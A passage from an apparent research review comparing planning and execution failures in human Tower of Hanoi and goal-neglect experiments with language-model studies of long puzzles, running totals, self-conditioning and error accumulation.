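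The fourth move took an average of 2.7 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption, and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. In a second experiment, the move took 4.1 seconds after a mood checklist and 5.1 seconds after a logic question, although people had spent about the same time on each. If people stored their goals in a perfect stack, interruptions would cause no delay. Fading over time explains why longer interruptions cause more delay, but not why harder ones do. Altmann and Trafton's account can explain both if the logic question creates more goals that compete with the old one, though Hodgetts and Jones say the model would need further work to cover this properly. In a similar pair of experiments, *Interrupting Problem Solving* found that the delay was also longer when the interruption came earlier in the problem.

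The interruptions had no reliable effect on accuracy in Hodgetts and Jones's experiments. The problems were short, and people could see both the puzzle and the target again afterward, so they could work out their next move if they had forgotten it. Losing the goal slowed them down, but a score based only on success would not have shown this effect.

In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick found a case where it was better not to spare people's memory. They gave four-disk problems to 36 students who did not know the puzzle. One group could always see the target arrangement. A second group had to move the mouse to uncover it, and a third had to move the mouse and then wait 2.5 seconds.

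The group that had to wait did best, averaging 18.2 moves per problem, compared with 22.7 for the group that could always see the target. It solved 50% of problems in the minimum number of moves, compared with 13%. Its members looked at the target only about 1.5 times per problem and thought longer before the first move, but took no longer overall. In a second experiment, with 54 students and 10-second interruptions, the group that had to wait again needed fewer moves than the group that could always see the target.

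Morgan and Patrick think the wait encouraged people to memorise the target and plan ahead, which also made their goals more resistant to interruption. Nobody had taught these students a strategy, and only the group that had to wait produced more perfect solutions as the experiment went on. The extra demand on memory seems to have improved their plans. An evaluator who makes information harder to reach in order to test only execution may therefore change the planning as well.

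Morgan and Patrick also mention a 2010 study that challenges all three accounts of goal memory. Patsenko and Altmann recorded the eye movements of people who had learned and practised the recursive strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, and suggested that perception and attention could explain their performance better than stored plans and goals. Even when someone has been taught a plan and says they used it, the plan may not have produced their moves.

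### Good plans, poor plans and a second task

Varying planning and execution independently separates them more directly. Law, Trawley and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of working memory load on task execution*, did this with errands in a virtual office building. Students had eight minutes to complete a list of eleven instructions, such as collecting a newspaper, delivering a package and sorting folders. Half memorised the list in an efficient order and half in a poor one. They all had to recall the whole list in order without a mistake before starting, but could change the order once they began.

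The poor order was a bad plan because it required people to turn on a cinema at 5 minutes 30 seconds and, three errands later, to meet someone before the 3-minute mark.

Everyone did the errands twice, once with no other task and once while doing a second task that loaded working memory. The second task differed between experiments. The table gives average scores out of 20.

| Second task | Good plan, errands alone | Good plan, with second task | Poor plan, errands alone | Poor plan, with second task |
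|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the word "December" | 10.60 | 10.55 | 10.05 | 10.50 |
| Naming months in random order | 11.44 | 6.38 | 12.06 | 7.00 |
| Saying where sounds came from | 14.53 | 8.82 | 13.53 | 10.00 |

Doing a second task, either naming random months or locating sounds, lowered scores sharply, whichever plan people had learned. Plan quality made no significant difference in any of the experiments. People with the poor plan noticed that it was poor and rearranged it as they went, even while doing a second task. The second tasks did not affect how closely people kept to the order they had learned.

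So load made people worse at carrying out the errands but not at repairing their plans. They still remembered the list afterwards, with average recall above 90% in every condition. Law and colleagues suggest that naming months interfered with retrieving the errands at the moment people needed them. This would make many of the failures lapses, in Reason's sense, even though people could recall the errands when asked a few minutes later.

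The type of load mattered too. Repeating "December", which keeps people from rehearsing words silently, had no effect on scores. Naming months led people to complete fewer errands. Locating sounds did too, and it also led them to break more rules, such as by entering the wrong room or using a staircase in the wrong direction. An experimenter who tried only the first task would have concluded that memory load was harmless.

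The experiment compared people who had learned good plans with people who had learned bad ones, but many in the second group then repaired their plans, so it did not really compare good plans with bad ones. To measure how much a bad plan hurts performance, an experimenter would have to stop people from changing it, or at least record the plan they ended up following.

### Knowing without saying, and saying without doing

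Two lines of research suggest that when people are asked what their plan was, their answers can be misleading about whether they had one.

Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, used a computer puzzle with five balls in five boxes. The aim is to get all the balls out, but a ball can move only when its box is open, and the boxes open and close according to a hidden rule. Almost every position has only two legal moves, one towards the goal and one away from it. The goal is 21 moves from the starting position.

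While solving the puzzle, people listened to a stream of letters and had to remember the last one, two or three, while a control group did not have to remember any. On the first attempt, people with a heavier load needed more moves, but only because they wandered back and forth for longer. Nearly everyone eventually began to move quickly and directly towards the goal, and this final run averaged about 18 moves whatever the load. On the second attempt, people had to remember either two letters or none, and the load made no difference. Reber and Kotovsky concluded that load interfered with learning the solution but not with executing it.

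This looks like the reverse of what Carpenter and colleagues found, but the two solutions place different demands on memory. The recursive procedure requires people to keep generating and remembering subgoals, while the balls puzzle can be solved by never undoing the last move, which requires almost no memory. Load will harm execution if the plan gives a person a lot to remember, and may have no effect if it doesn't. Most people also went back to exploring for a while during the second attempt before their final run, so that attempt was not pure execution.

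After the first attempt, Reber and Kotovsky asked people to write down how they had solved the puzzle. On a scale from 1 (nothing useful) to 5 (a complete strategy), 58 of 76 answers scored 2 or less, and none scored 5. Yet people with poor answers improved significantly on the second attempt. An evaluator who relied on their answers would have concluded that they had no plan.

People can also remember a rule and state it correctly but not follow it, which is called goal neglect. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) studies this failure and describes an earlier experiment in which John Duncan and colleagues showed people pairs of digits inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched only in colour or only in form, the person had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, the person had to do nothing. Some people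 consistently pressed a key when the shapes matched in both, and then recalled the rule correctly at the end.

Half of the participants had also learned rules for digits without shapes. The researchers told them that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. These participants neglected the rules for shapes much more often than the others, although both groups were doing the same task. The neglect therefore depended on how complex the instructions were, not on how much people had to keep track of during the task.

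Bhandari and Duncan then tested whether it mattered how the extra rules were organised. They gave people tasks with two separate parts and added rules to one part or the other. Extra rules made people more likely to neglect a rule in the same part, but not in the other part. The neglect developed over the first few trials, then stabilised. As in earlier studies, it was more common in people with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the kind of reasoning that the Raven test measures.

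Goal neglect fits badly into Reason's categories. It does not look like a lapse, because the person remembers the rule, and it is not a violation, because the person is not breaking the rule on purpose. If the plan is the set of rules the person can recite, goal neglect is an execution failure. But the rule may never have become part of the plan that guided the person's responses, which would make it a planning failure. Either way, retrying may help less than it would after an ordinary slip, because the person may keep neglecting the rule for the rest of the task.

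### The planning inside execution

Carpenter and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing execution alone, but the students still had to do some planning. After move 8 of the four-disk puzzle, disk 4 is in its final place and the other three disks are stacked on peg B. The solver must then work out where disks 3, 2 and 1 should go, as if starting a three-disk puzzle. A mistake here is again an execution failure at the level of the procedure and a planning failure at the level of single moves.

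The researchers say the procedure takes some abstract reasoning, since the solver has to recognise each new arrangement of disks as a smaller tower to move. They think this probably accounts for part of the correlation with the Raven test. The errors on high-load moves may also be partly errors of reasoning.

A different rule would remove the need for subgoals. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. If the direction is A to B to C and back to A for an even number of disks, and the reverse for an odd number, this produces the same moves as the recursive procedure. The solver has to remember only the direction and whether it just moved the smallest disk.

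None of these Tower of Hanoi experiments taught people that rule or gave them the full list of moves. Doing so would be a good test of the memory explanation, because moves 1, 5, 9 and 13 would then be no harder than any other odd-numbered move. If errors still clustered on those four moves, subgoals could not be the cause.

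## Why do language models fail at long Tower of Hanoi problems?

Students who had learned a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi still made errors, mostly on moves that required new subgoals. Language models also fail on larger towers, but nobody checked beforehand that they knew a procedure. Most of the debate about whether the models knew one concerns a single set of experiments by researchers at Apple.

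### The collapse at eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all of which can be made larger or smaller. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping them. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

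The researchers focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move in a single answer, without tools. A program checked the moves one by one. Any legal route to the goal counted as a success, even if longer than necessary.

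Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 and 255 moves) and almost never succeeded with more. They also wrote less reasoning near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The first illegal move came early. On eight disks, it typically came at around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures). On ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it usually came within about the first 100. The checking program tested only whether each move was legal, so a model may have left the route to the goal earlier, as the solver in the move-5 run did one move before the evaluator stopped it.

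Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive procedure to the prompt and told the models they could use it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

The three-pair River Crossing puzzle takes 11 crossings, but the models typically broke a rule by the fourth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore make 31 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing.

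### A missing procedure

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have no problem-solving ability that generalises, and River Crossing is probably their best evidence. If moves in the two puzzles were equally hard to carry out, a solver reliable enough for 31 moves in Tower of Hanoi would easily manage 11 in River Crossing. They suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had seen solutions to Tower of Hanoi but not to these versions of River Crossing. On this view, the models solve small towers by using familiar solutions and fail on large ones because they never had a rule that works for any number of disks.

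Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* goes further, arguing that models that cannot solve the puzzle seem very unlikely to lead to human-level AI, since Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957 and first-semester students solve it routinely. But it also acknowledges that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Several of Carpenter and colleagues' students could not finish the eight-disk puzzle even after learning and practising the procedure. Failure at that size is therefore weak evidence that a solver doesn't know the procedure.

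### A known procedure, badly executed

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The programs used the recursive procedure correctly, so the models did have a general procedure in some form.

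The recursive program is a standard textbook example, so a model could reproduce it from memory without using it to list moves. People who show goal neglect can likewise state a rule correctly but fail to act on it.

Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt did not help. This shows that poor execution was enough to make them fail, but not that they could have planned the solution unaided. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) treats the result as evidence that the models failed in execution, because the algorithm should have helped if they had lacked only a procedure. But a model that lacked the procedure and would also have executed it badly would fail with or without the algorithm in the prompt.

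Even when the models were given an algorithm, they had more to do than execute moves. They still had to expand the recursive procedure into single moves and work out the subgoals along the way. For Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues supplied a search program that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, which takes far more work to follow by hand than a direct solution.

Pushkin and Abbé gave their models a strategy for Checker Jumping, based on recognising positions from which no solution is possible, and asked for only one move per prompt. With 11 checkers on each side, which takes 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 14% of its attempts. It completed 76% when it answered each step repeatedly and a vote decided the move. Shojaee and colleagues' models were already failing with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. The two experiments also used different models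 and prompts, so the better strategy may explain only part of the gap.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen argues that many of the recorded failures were not reasoning failures. A model that can apply the pattern may stop rather than write out thousands of moves, and the checking program would still score its answer as zero. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a full answer for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. The River Crossing tests also included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

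Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. Their main finding did not depend on either. The list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models' accuracy collapses well before they reach the token limit. Lawsen now argues that the models cut their lists short before the limit forces them to. That may be true of some attempts, but it cannot explain an illegal move among the first hundred, because cutting a correct list short does not introduce illegal moves.

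Some critics blamed these failures on the randomness with which models usually choose each token. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when this randomness was turned off. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine, so if anything the randomness helped.

The River Crossing evidence has held up less well. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people or four. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

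A boat for four makes the river-crossing puzzle easy at any size, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. This plan is very short and takes almost no memory to follow, so the length of the answer was not a major obstacle. The hard versions have few solutions and no such pattern, which suggests that the difficulty was finding a plan. Gemini also solved the puzzle with a boat for two, so the failures on 11 crossings were specific to the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested.

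### What a correct opening proves

Making 100 correct moves on ten disks does not prove that a model knew the plan and slipped at move 101, because a model that had memorised the opening would make the same moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model could use one memorised opening for many puzzles. To move ten disks from A to C, the solver must first move nine to B, which requires first moving eight to C. The first 255 moves of the ten-disk solution are therefore the eight-disk solution, and the twelve-disk solution likewise begins with the whole ten-disk solution.

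Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves on ten disks but fewer than 50 on twelve, even though the correct moves are identical over that stretch. Harder moves therefore cannot explain the difference. A single memorised list of moves doesn't explain it either, because the list would run out at the same place in both puzzles. Chance might explain it, because if the model had the same small chance of error on every move, its first error would come at very different points in different attempts, and an average over 25 attempts could easily be off by a fifth.

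Another comparison suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the failures. The reasoning models solved over half of the towers that take about 100 moves, but on eight disks they typically made an illegal move by move 40 or 50. The eight-disk solution starts with the seven-disk solution, with pegs B and C swapped, so the models seem to have made more errors on much the same moves when those moves began a longer list. These figures are approximate and come from several models, but a constant error rate would not produce them.

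The models may have failed because they worked less carefully when the answer was going to be long. Their working became shorter at around these sizes. Lawsen also reports that on large towers, models go straight to the final list without writing out each position as they reason. If so, they may have had the right procedure but skipped the working needed to carry it out.

An evaluator can test whether a model has memorised an opening or learned a general rule by starting it in the middle of a solution. A model that has memorised only the opening should fail almost at once, while one that has learned a rule should do about as well as it does from the usual starting position. Positions off the shortest path would make an even better test, since standard solutions do not pass through them. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) describes a puzzle generator that can produce such problems,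 with three to twelve disks in random starting positions and arbitrary peg labels.

Pushkin and Abbé came close to running this test. They gave o4-mini the best strategy, then asked for the next move from each position along the shortest path, 25 times per position. With up to 12 disks, it never gave more than two wrong answers (8%) at any position. A memorised opening cannot explain correct answers thousands of moves into a solution. However, because the strategy was in the prompt, the result shows only that o4-mini could apply it anywhere along that path. Repeating the experiment without the strategy would show whether the model already knew it.

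### Keeping track of the disks

A model can also fail because it loses track of where the disks are. It may then apply a correct procedure to the wrong position. Several researchers have tested this by giving the model the current position, so that it has less to track.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, and each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. The model no longer had to write a long answer or keep track of the disks over hundreds of moves. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, in ten attempts at each number of disks. So neither the length of the answer nor gradually losing track of the disks can fully explain the failures.

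But this method also discards the solver's subgoals. A solver that restarts halfway from the position alone must work out again where every disk needs to go, which requires a procedure that works from any position. Pushkin and Abbé's models had one in the prompt, and they generally did better with one move per prompt than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Fresh starts may help only models that have such a procedure, although the two experiments used different models.

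Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns. The pair struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting any closer to the goal. They could evidently follow the rules but failed to find moves that led to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed the need to remember the position. Their models moved one disk at a time by calling a tool. A program carried out each move, blocked it if it was illegal, and reported the new position. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off and DeepSeek V3.1 on up to eight disks. The prompt didn't include a procedure for solving the puzzle.

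Both models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they had to list the whole solution in one answer. They got caught in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the moves they had made from there. The program reported every position, so forgetting the position cannot have caused these failures. The models were choosing bad moves, which is a planning failure at the level of single moves.

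Su and colleagues suggest that models may do better with a single answer than with the tool because they can recite a solution from training. That would support the idea of memorised openings, but the tool version also filled the prompt with the model's own earlier moves, including the bad ones. Those moves could themselves cause errors, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make fewer errors after researchers delete earlier turns. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once and tested no reasoning models with the tool, so the comparison needs repeating.

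A seven-disk attempt in *BeyondBench* shows how a check on legal moves can miss a planning error. Srivastava and colleagues count the first 22 moves by Qwen3-4B, a small model run without thinking, as correct. But at move 23 disk 5 was still on its starting peg, and the shortest solution moves it at move 16, so the model had left the shortest path by move 16 at the latest. If it then lost track of the disks at move 23, that was not its first error, and better memory for the position would not have returned it to the shortest path.

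Pushkin and Abbé measured the two kinds of error directly by having o4-mini give both its move and the resulting position at each step. In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors were wrong moves. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini mostly chose a good move but then wrote down the wrong board, often omitting one checker from a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé think the Tower of Hanoi is easier to keep track of because every disk has its own number.

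In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at certain positions, so a majority vote usually picked a wrong move. These were execution failures, because the model had a good strategy and usually chose good moves overall. Retrying is therefore a less reliable test than the move-5 run might suggest, since an error that recurs on every retry may still be an execution error.

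### A rule without subgoals

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave models a rule that requires no subgoals. To choose the disk for move *n*, the model writes *n* in binary and finds the last 1. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 moves the third-smallest disk.

The researchers kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many of the opening moves they asked for. They labelled the disks in random order, so a memorised list of disk numbers would have been wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as the number of moves grew. Heavy subgoal load may make the puzzle harder for models, as it seems to for people, but models can fail without it.

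Raju and Netrapalli explain the decline through attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each piece of earlier text. They propose that these weights are always slightly off. The errors accumulate over a long text, and when they pass a threshold the model produces a wrong token. This leads to a formula for the chance of getting *c* moves right:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

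Here γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the ordinary gamma function. The parameter *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of ways a token could plausibly be wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table compares this simple version with a constant error rate per move. Both are set to give 50% accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves requested | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors (*q* = 2) |
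|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

If errors accumulate, a model that follows the same rule throughout can be almost perfect on short move lists and still fail on most lists a few times longer. This sharp drop can be mistaken for a limit of the model's understanding.

The formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results well. This supports the general idea that errors accumulate more than it supports the specific mechanism, because Raju and Netrapalli got comparably good fits with a different assumption about how the errors add up.

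The researchers' formula failed completely in only one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. The model's accuracy rose and fell erratically with length, and the researchers suspected that it was using different methods for different lengths. When they told it to use a single method, the formula fitted. If they are right, the erratic accuracy came partly from the model's choice of method, which is part of planning.

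### Newer models and code

These Tower of Hanoi figures all come from models from 2025 or earlier, so eight disks may not be the limit for current models. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, the newer GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers on each side in 80% of attempts, which takes 323 correct moves in a row. The prompt included the strategy, and the researchers used a method that looks several moves ahead when the answers for a single step disagree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving a tower that takes over a million moves, though that system also supplied the rule for each step.

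Shojaee and colleagues did not allow code because they wanted to test whether models could reason through the steps themselves. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, without software. That is reasonable for their question, but many deployed agents can write and run programs. On *BeyondBench*, which covers 44 kinds of task, Srivastava and colleagues found that without tools, overall accuracy dropped by about 17% for GPT-5 and about 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

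Letting a model write code also changes how to interpret its failures. When a program solves the Tower of Hanoi, the computer makes the moves, which rules out slips such as losing track of the position or forgetting a subgoal. If the tower still ends up on the wrong peg, the program, and so the plan, is probably wrong. An evaluator can therefore learn more by running the same puzzles with and without code than from either test alone. A model that succeeds only with code has a usable procedure but needs help carrying it out.

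## How long can a model carry out a plan it is given?

A model that has the right procedure for the Tower of Hanoi still has to use it to work out each move. The running-total task that Sinha and colleagues designed leaves almost nothing to work out, so it isolates execution better.

### A running total

The researchers gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, they gave it one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to its running total and report the new total. The words serve as the plan because they determine which numbers to add and when. The dictionary provides the knowledge, so the model only has to look up the numbers and keep the total.

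Suppose the dictionary includes alarm (88), coach (−31), doubt (−64), cable (−32), alone (46) and could (25), and each turn has two words. The table shows an invented run with one error.

| Turn | Words | Correct total | Model's total | Turn correct? | Task correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 0 + 88 − 31 = 57 | 57 | yes | yes |
| 2 | doubt, cable | 57 − 64 − 32 = −39 | −29 | no | no |
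| 3 | alone, could | −39 + 46 + 25 = 32 | 42 | yes | no |

In turn 3, the model adds 71 to its own total of −29 and gets 42. The −29 was already wrong, so 42 is wrong too, but the turn counts as correct because the model added correctly.

A step is one lookup and addition, and a turn is one exchange with the model, which may contain several steps. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model carries out a particular step correctly from whatever total it had before. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no errors up to that point. A run with one slip therefore counts against task accuracy from then on, but it counts against turn accuracy on later turns only if the model makes new errors. Because the numbers span a wide range, a second error is unlikely to cancel the first.

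### Failure within 15 turns

In the main experiment, each turn had one word and the models had to answer without writing out any working. Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and three Gemma3 models, ranging in size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time.

Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate would have to get about 4.5% of its turns wrong to fall that far that soon, but in these runs turn accuracy dropped over time. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a test of single steps would have missed.

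The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they were given the numbers and had to add them to a running total, but they still did much better than on the full task, where they also had to look the numbers up.

A few of the recorded errors were format violations. These occurred in roughly 10% of samples, and more often with Qwen3-8B because it wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total was allowed. Sinha and colleagues had forbidden any working, so they counted these as errors. The rule is reasonable, but a model that breaks it may have added the numbers correctly.

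### Earlier errors or a longer context?

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen together. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with made-up ones in the same format and controlling the share of wrong totals. They then compared accuracy at the same late turn, such as turn 100, so the history's length stayed fixed while its error rate varied.

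Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. This second effect is self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors.

Larger models could carry out longer plans but were still prone to self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in it rose.

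Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after several wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when the context contains good examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) looks for a similar effect in agents that run on small language models and repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It measures the effect of merely leaving the failed call's text in the transcript. It also cites earlier evidence that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to repeat it.

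Because of self-conditioning, the number of errors in a run is a poor guide to what went wrong. Two models may be equally likely to make a first slip, but one may then make twenty more as a result, and its transcript would look like that of a model that never understood the task.

### Thinking as a protection

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

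Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right and may weaken a model's habit of simply continuing the text in its context. Their thinking from earlier turns is also removed from the context, so they may approach each turn afresh. When Sinha and colleagues read the models' thinking, they found no references to earlier answers.

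That second explanation depends on the task. All the earlier words are still in the context, so a model can recompute the total without relying on any of its previous answers. An agent that has already booked a flight or deleted a file cannot disregard its earlier actions as easily.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from making them less accurate. To test this, the researchers wrote a program to generate flawed working as well as wrong answers, because changing only the answers would have left a history of correct working followed by wrong totals. The Gemma3 models still got worse as errors in the history increased. Telling models to recheck the total each turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

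Some evidence from other tasks also suggests that thinking does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that such mistakes reduced performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which thinks before it answers. But these mistakes can come from the user, as in code the user wants to extend, and a model has more reason to build on a user's work than on a total it can recalculate.

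### Two thousand steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn. They searched for the largest number of words at which it still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models could not manage more than about six words. Thinking made an enormous difference:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
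|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. With only 20 to 50 runs for each of the most advanced models, chance could easily explain the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, but not GPT-5's lead.

These lengths may overstate how well the models can carry out steps that depend on one another. A model that receives 2,176 words at once can add the numbers in any order or in groups, so in theory it could do many of the additions in parallel. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and tried a less parallel version, in which each word stood for a 2×2 matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written working, but they managed many more with thinking. The experiments with one word per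 turn do not have this problem, because the next word arrives only after the model has answered.

How long a model can keep going also depends on whether it takes many short turns or a few long ones, which a single figure doesn't show. When the total number of steps was fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns, and badly with turns of intermediate length.

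The models in the table are now old, and more recent measurements use different tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. After six segments, 47% and 16% of their runs, respectively, were still on course. The small gap in reliability grew as Sinha and colleagues' formula predicts, but the agents had to work out for themselves how to complete each segment, so some of the failures may have been planning failures.

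### Following a written procedure

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) supplied the whole procedure but made its steps more varied. It tested 15 models on lists of 5 to 95 arithmetic operations. Each operation used earlier results, as in "divide the third number by the second". The models ranged from 1.5 billion to more than a trillion parameters but included none of the leading commercial ones. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest lists to 20% on the longest.

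Hard arithmetic caused some of this. Repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers, and models did about 35 percentage points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% even when every value stayed below 100. It also fell by about 24 points when an operation could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one.

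Panda and colleagues took ten models that usually showed their working and checked each step against the model's own earlier values, much as Sinha and colleagues do for step accuracy. Before the first error, the models completed 89% of the steps on the shortest lists and 28% on the longest. A constant error rate of 3.5% per step would give nearly the same figures, 90% and 28%, so these averages alone are no evidence that each step gets harder as the list gets longer.

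The kind of error did change as the lists got longer. Miscalculations were always the most common first error, but the share of first errors in which a model lost its place, by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result, rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. On the longest lists, 43% of wrong answers were runs that ended with no readable answer.

The count of errors also depends on how strict the checker is. One model, Magistral Small, got 52% of the way through its lists before its first error when the checker allowed a difference of 0.1%, and 85% when it allowed 1%, so many of its errors were rounding differences. Seven of the ten models reached the right final answer in 12–20% of cases despite a wrong step.

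Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, removed arithmetic altogether. They gave models a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, such as "from cat, on red, go to desk". On each turn, the model received an action and had to report the new state.

Two of these machines had 80 rules each. One had 40 states with 2 possible actions, and the other had 2 states with 40 possible actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had 100% task accuracy on the machine with 40 states, but only about 50% on the machine with 2. Samiei and colleagues think the model had more trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones than remembering the current state.

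However, the 50% is hard to interpret. The paper describes task accuracy as checking whether the reported state is correct, but also as requiring every earlier turn to be correct. Under the first description, a model that guessed between two states would also score 50%.

Smaller models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which Samiei and colleagues compare to self-conditioning. Because they did not edit the history, the growing context length could explain the decline equally well. Performance collapsed when models were given two actions per turn, but recovered substantially when they could think and write down the state between actions.

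### A million moves

If a model's earlier output leads it into error, one remedy is to stop showing it that output. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues did this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi and solved it in the minimum 1,048,575 moves.

Each move was a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended thinking. The request contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which a program put into the next request. The strategy works for any even number of disks. Like the rule without subgoals described earlier, it lets the solver choose each move from just the current position and the previous move.

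The system asked for each move several times, until one answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose that a single reply is right with probability *p* and that there is only one competing wrong answer. The chance that the right answer gets a lead of *k* votes first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and the chance of getting all *s* moves right is this number to the power *s*. With one wrong reply in a thousand, a system that took the first reply every time would have practically no chance of completing a million moves. With a lead of two votes its chance is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%.

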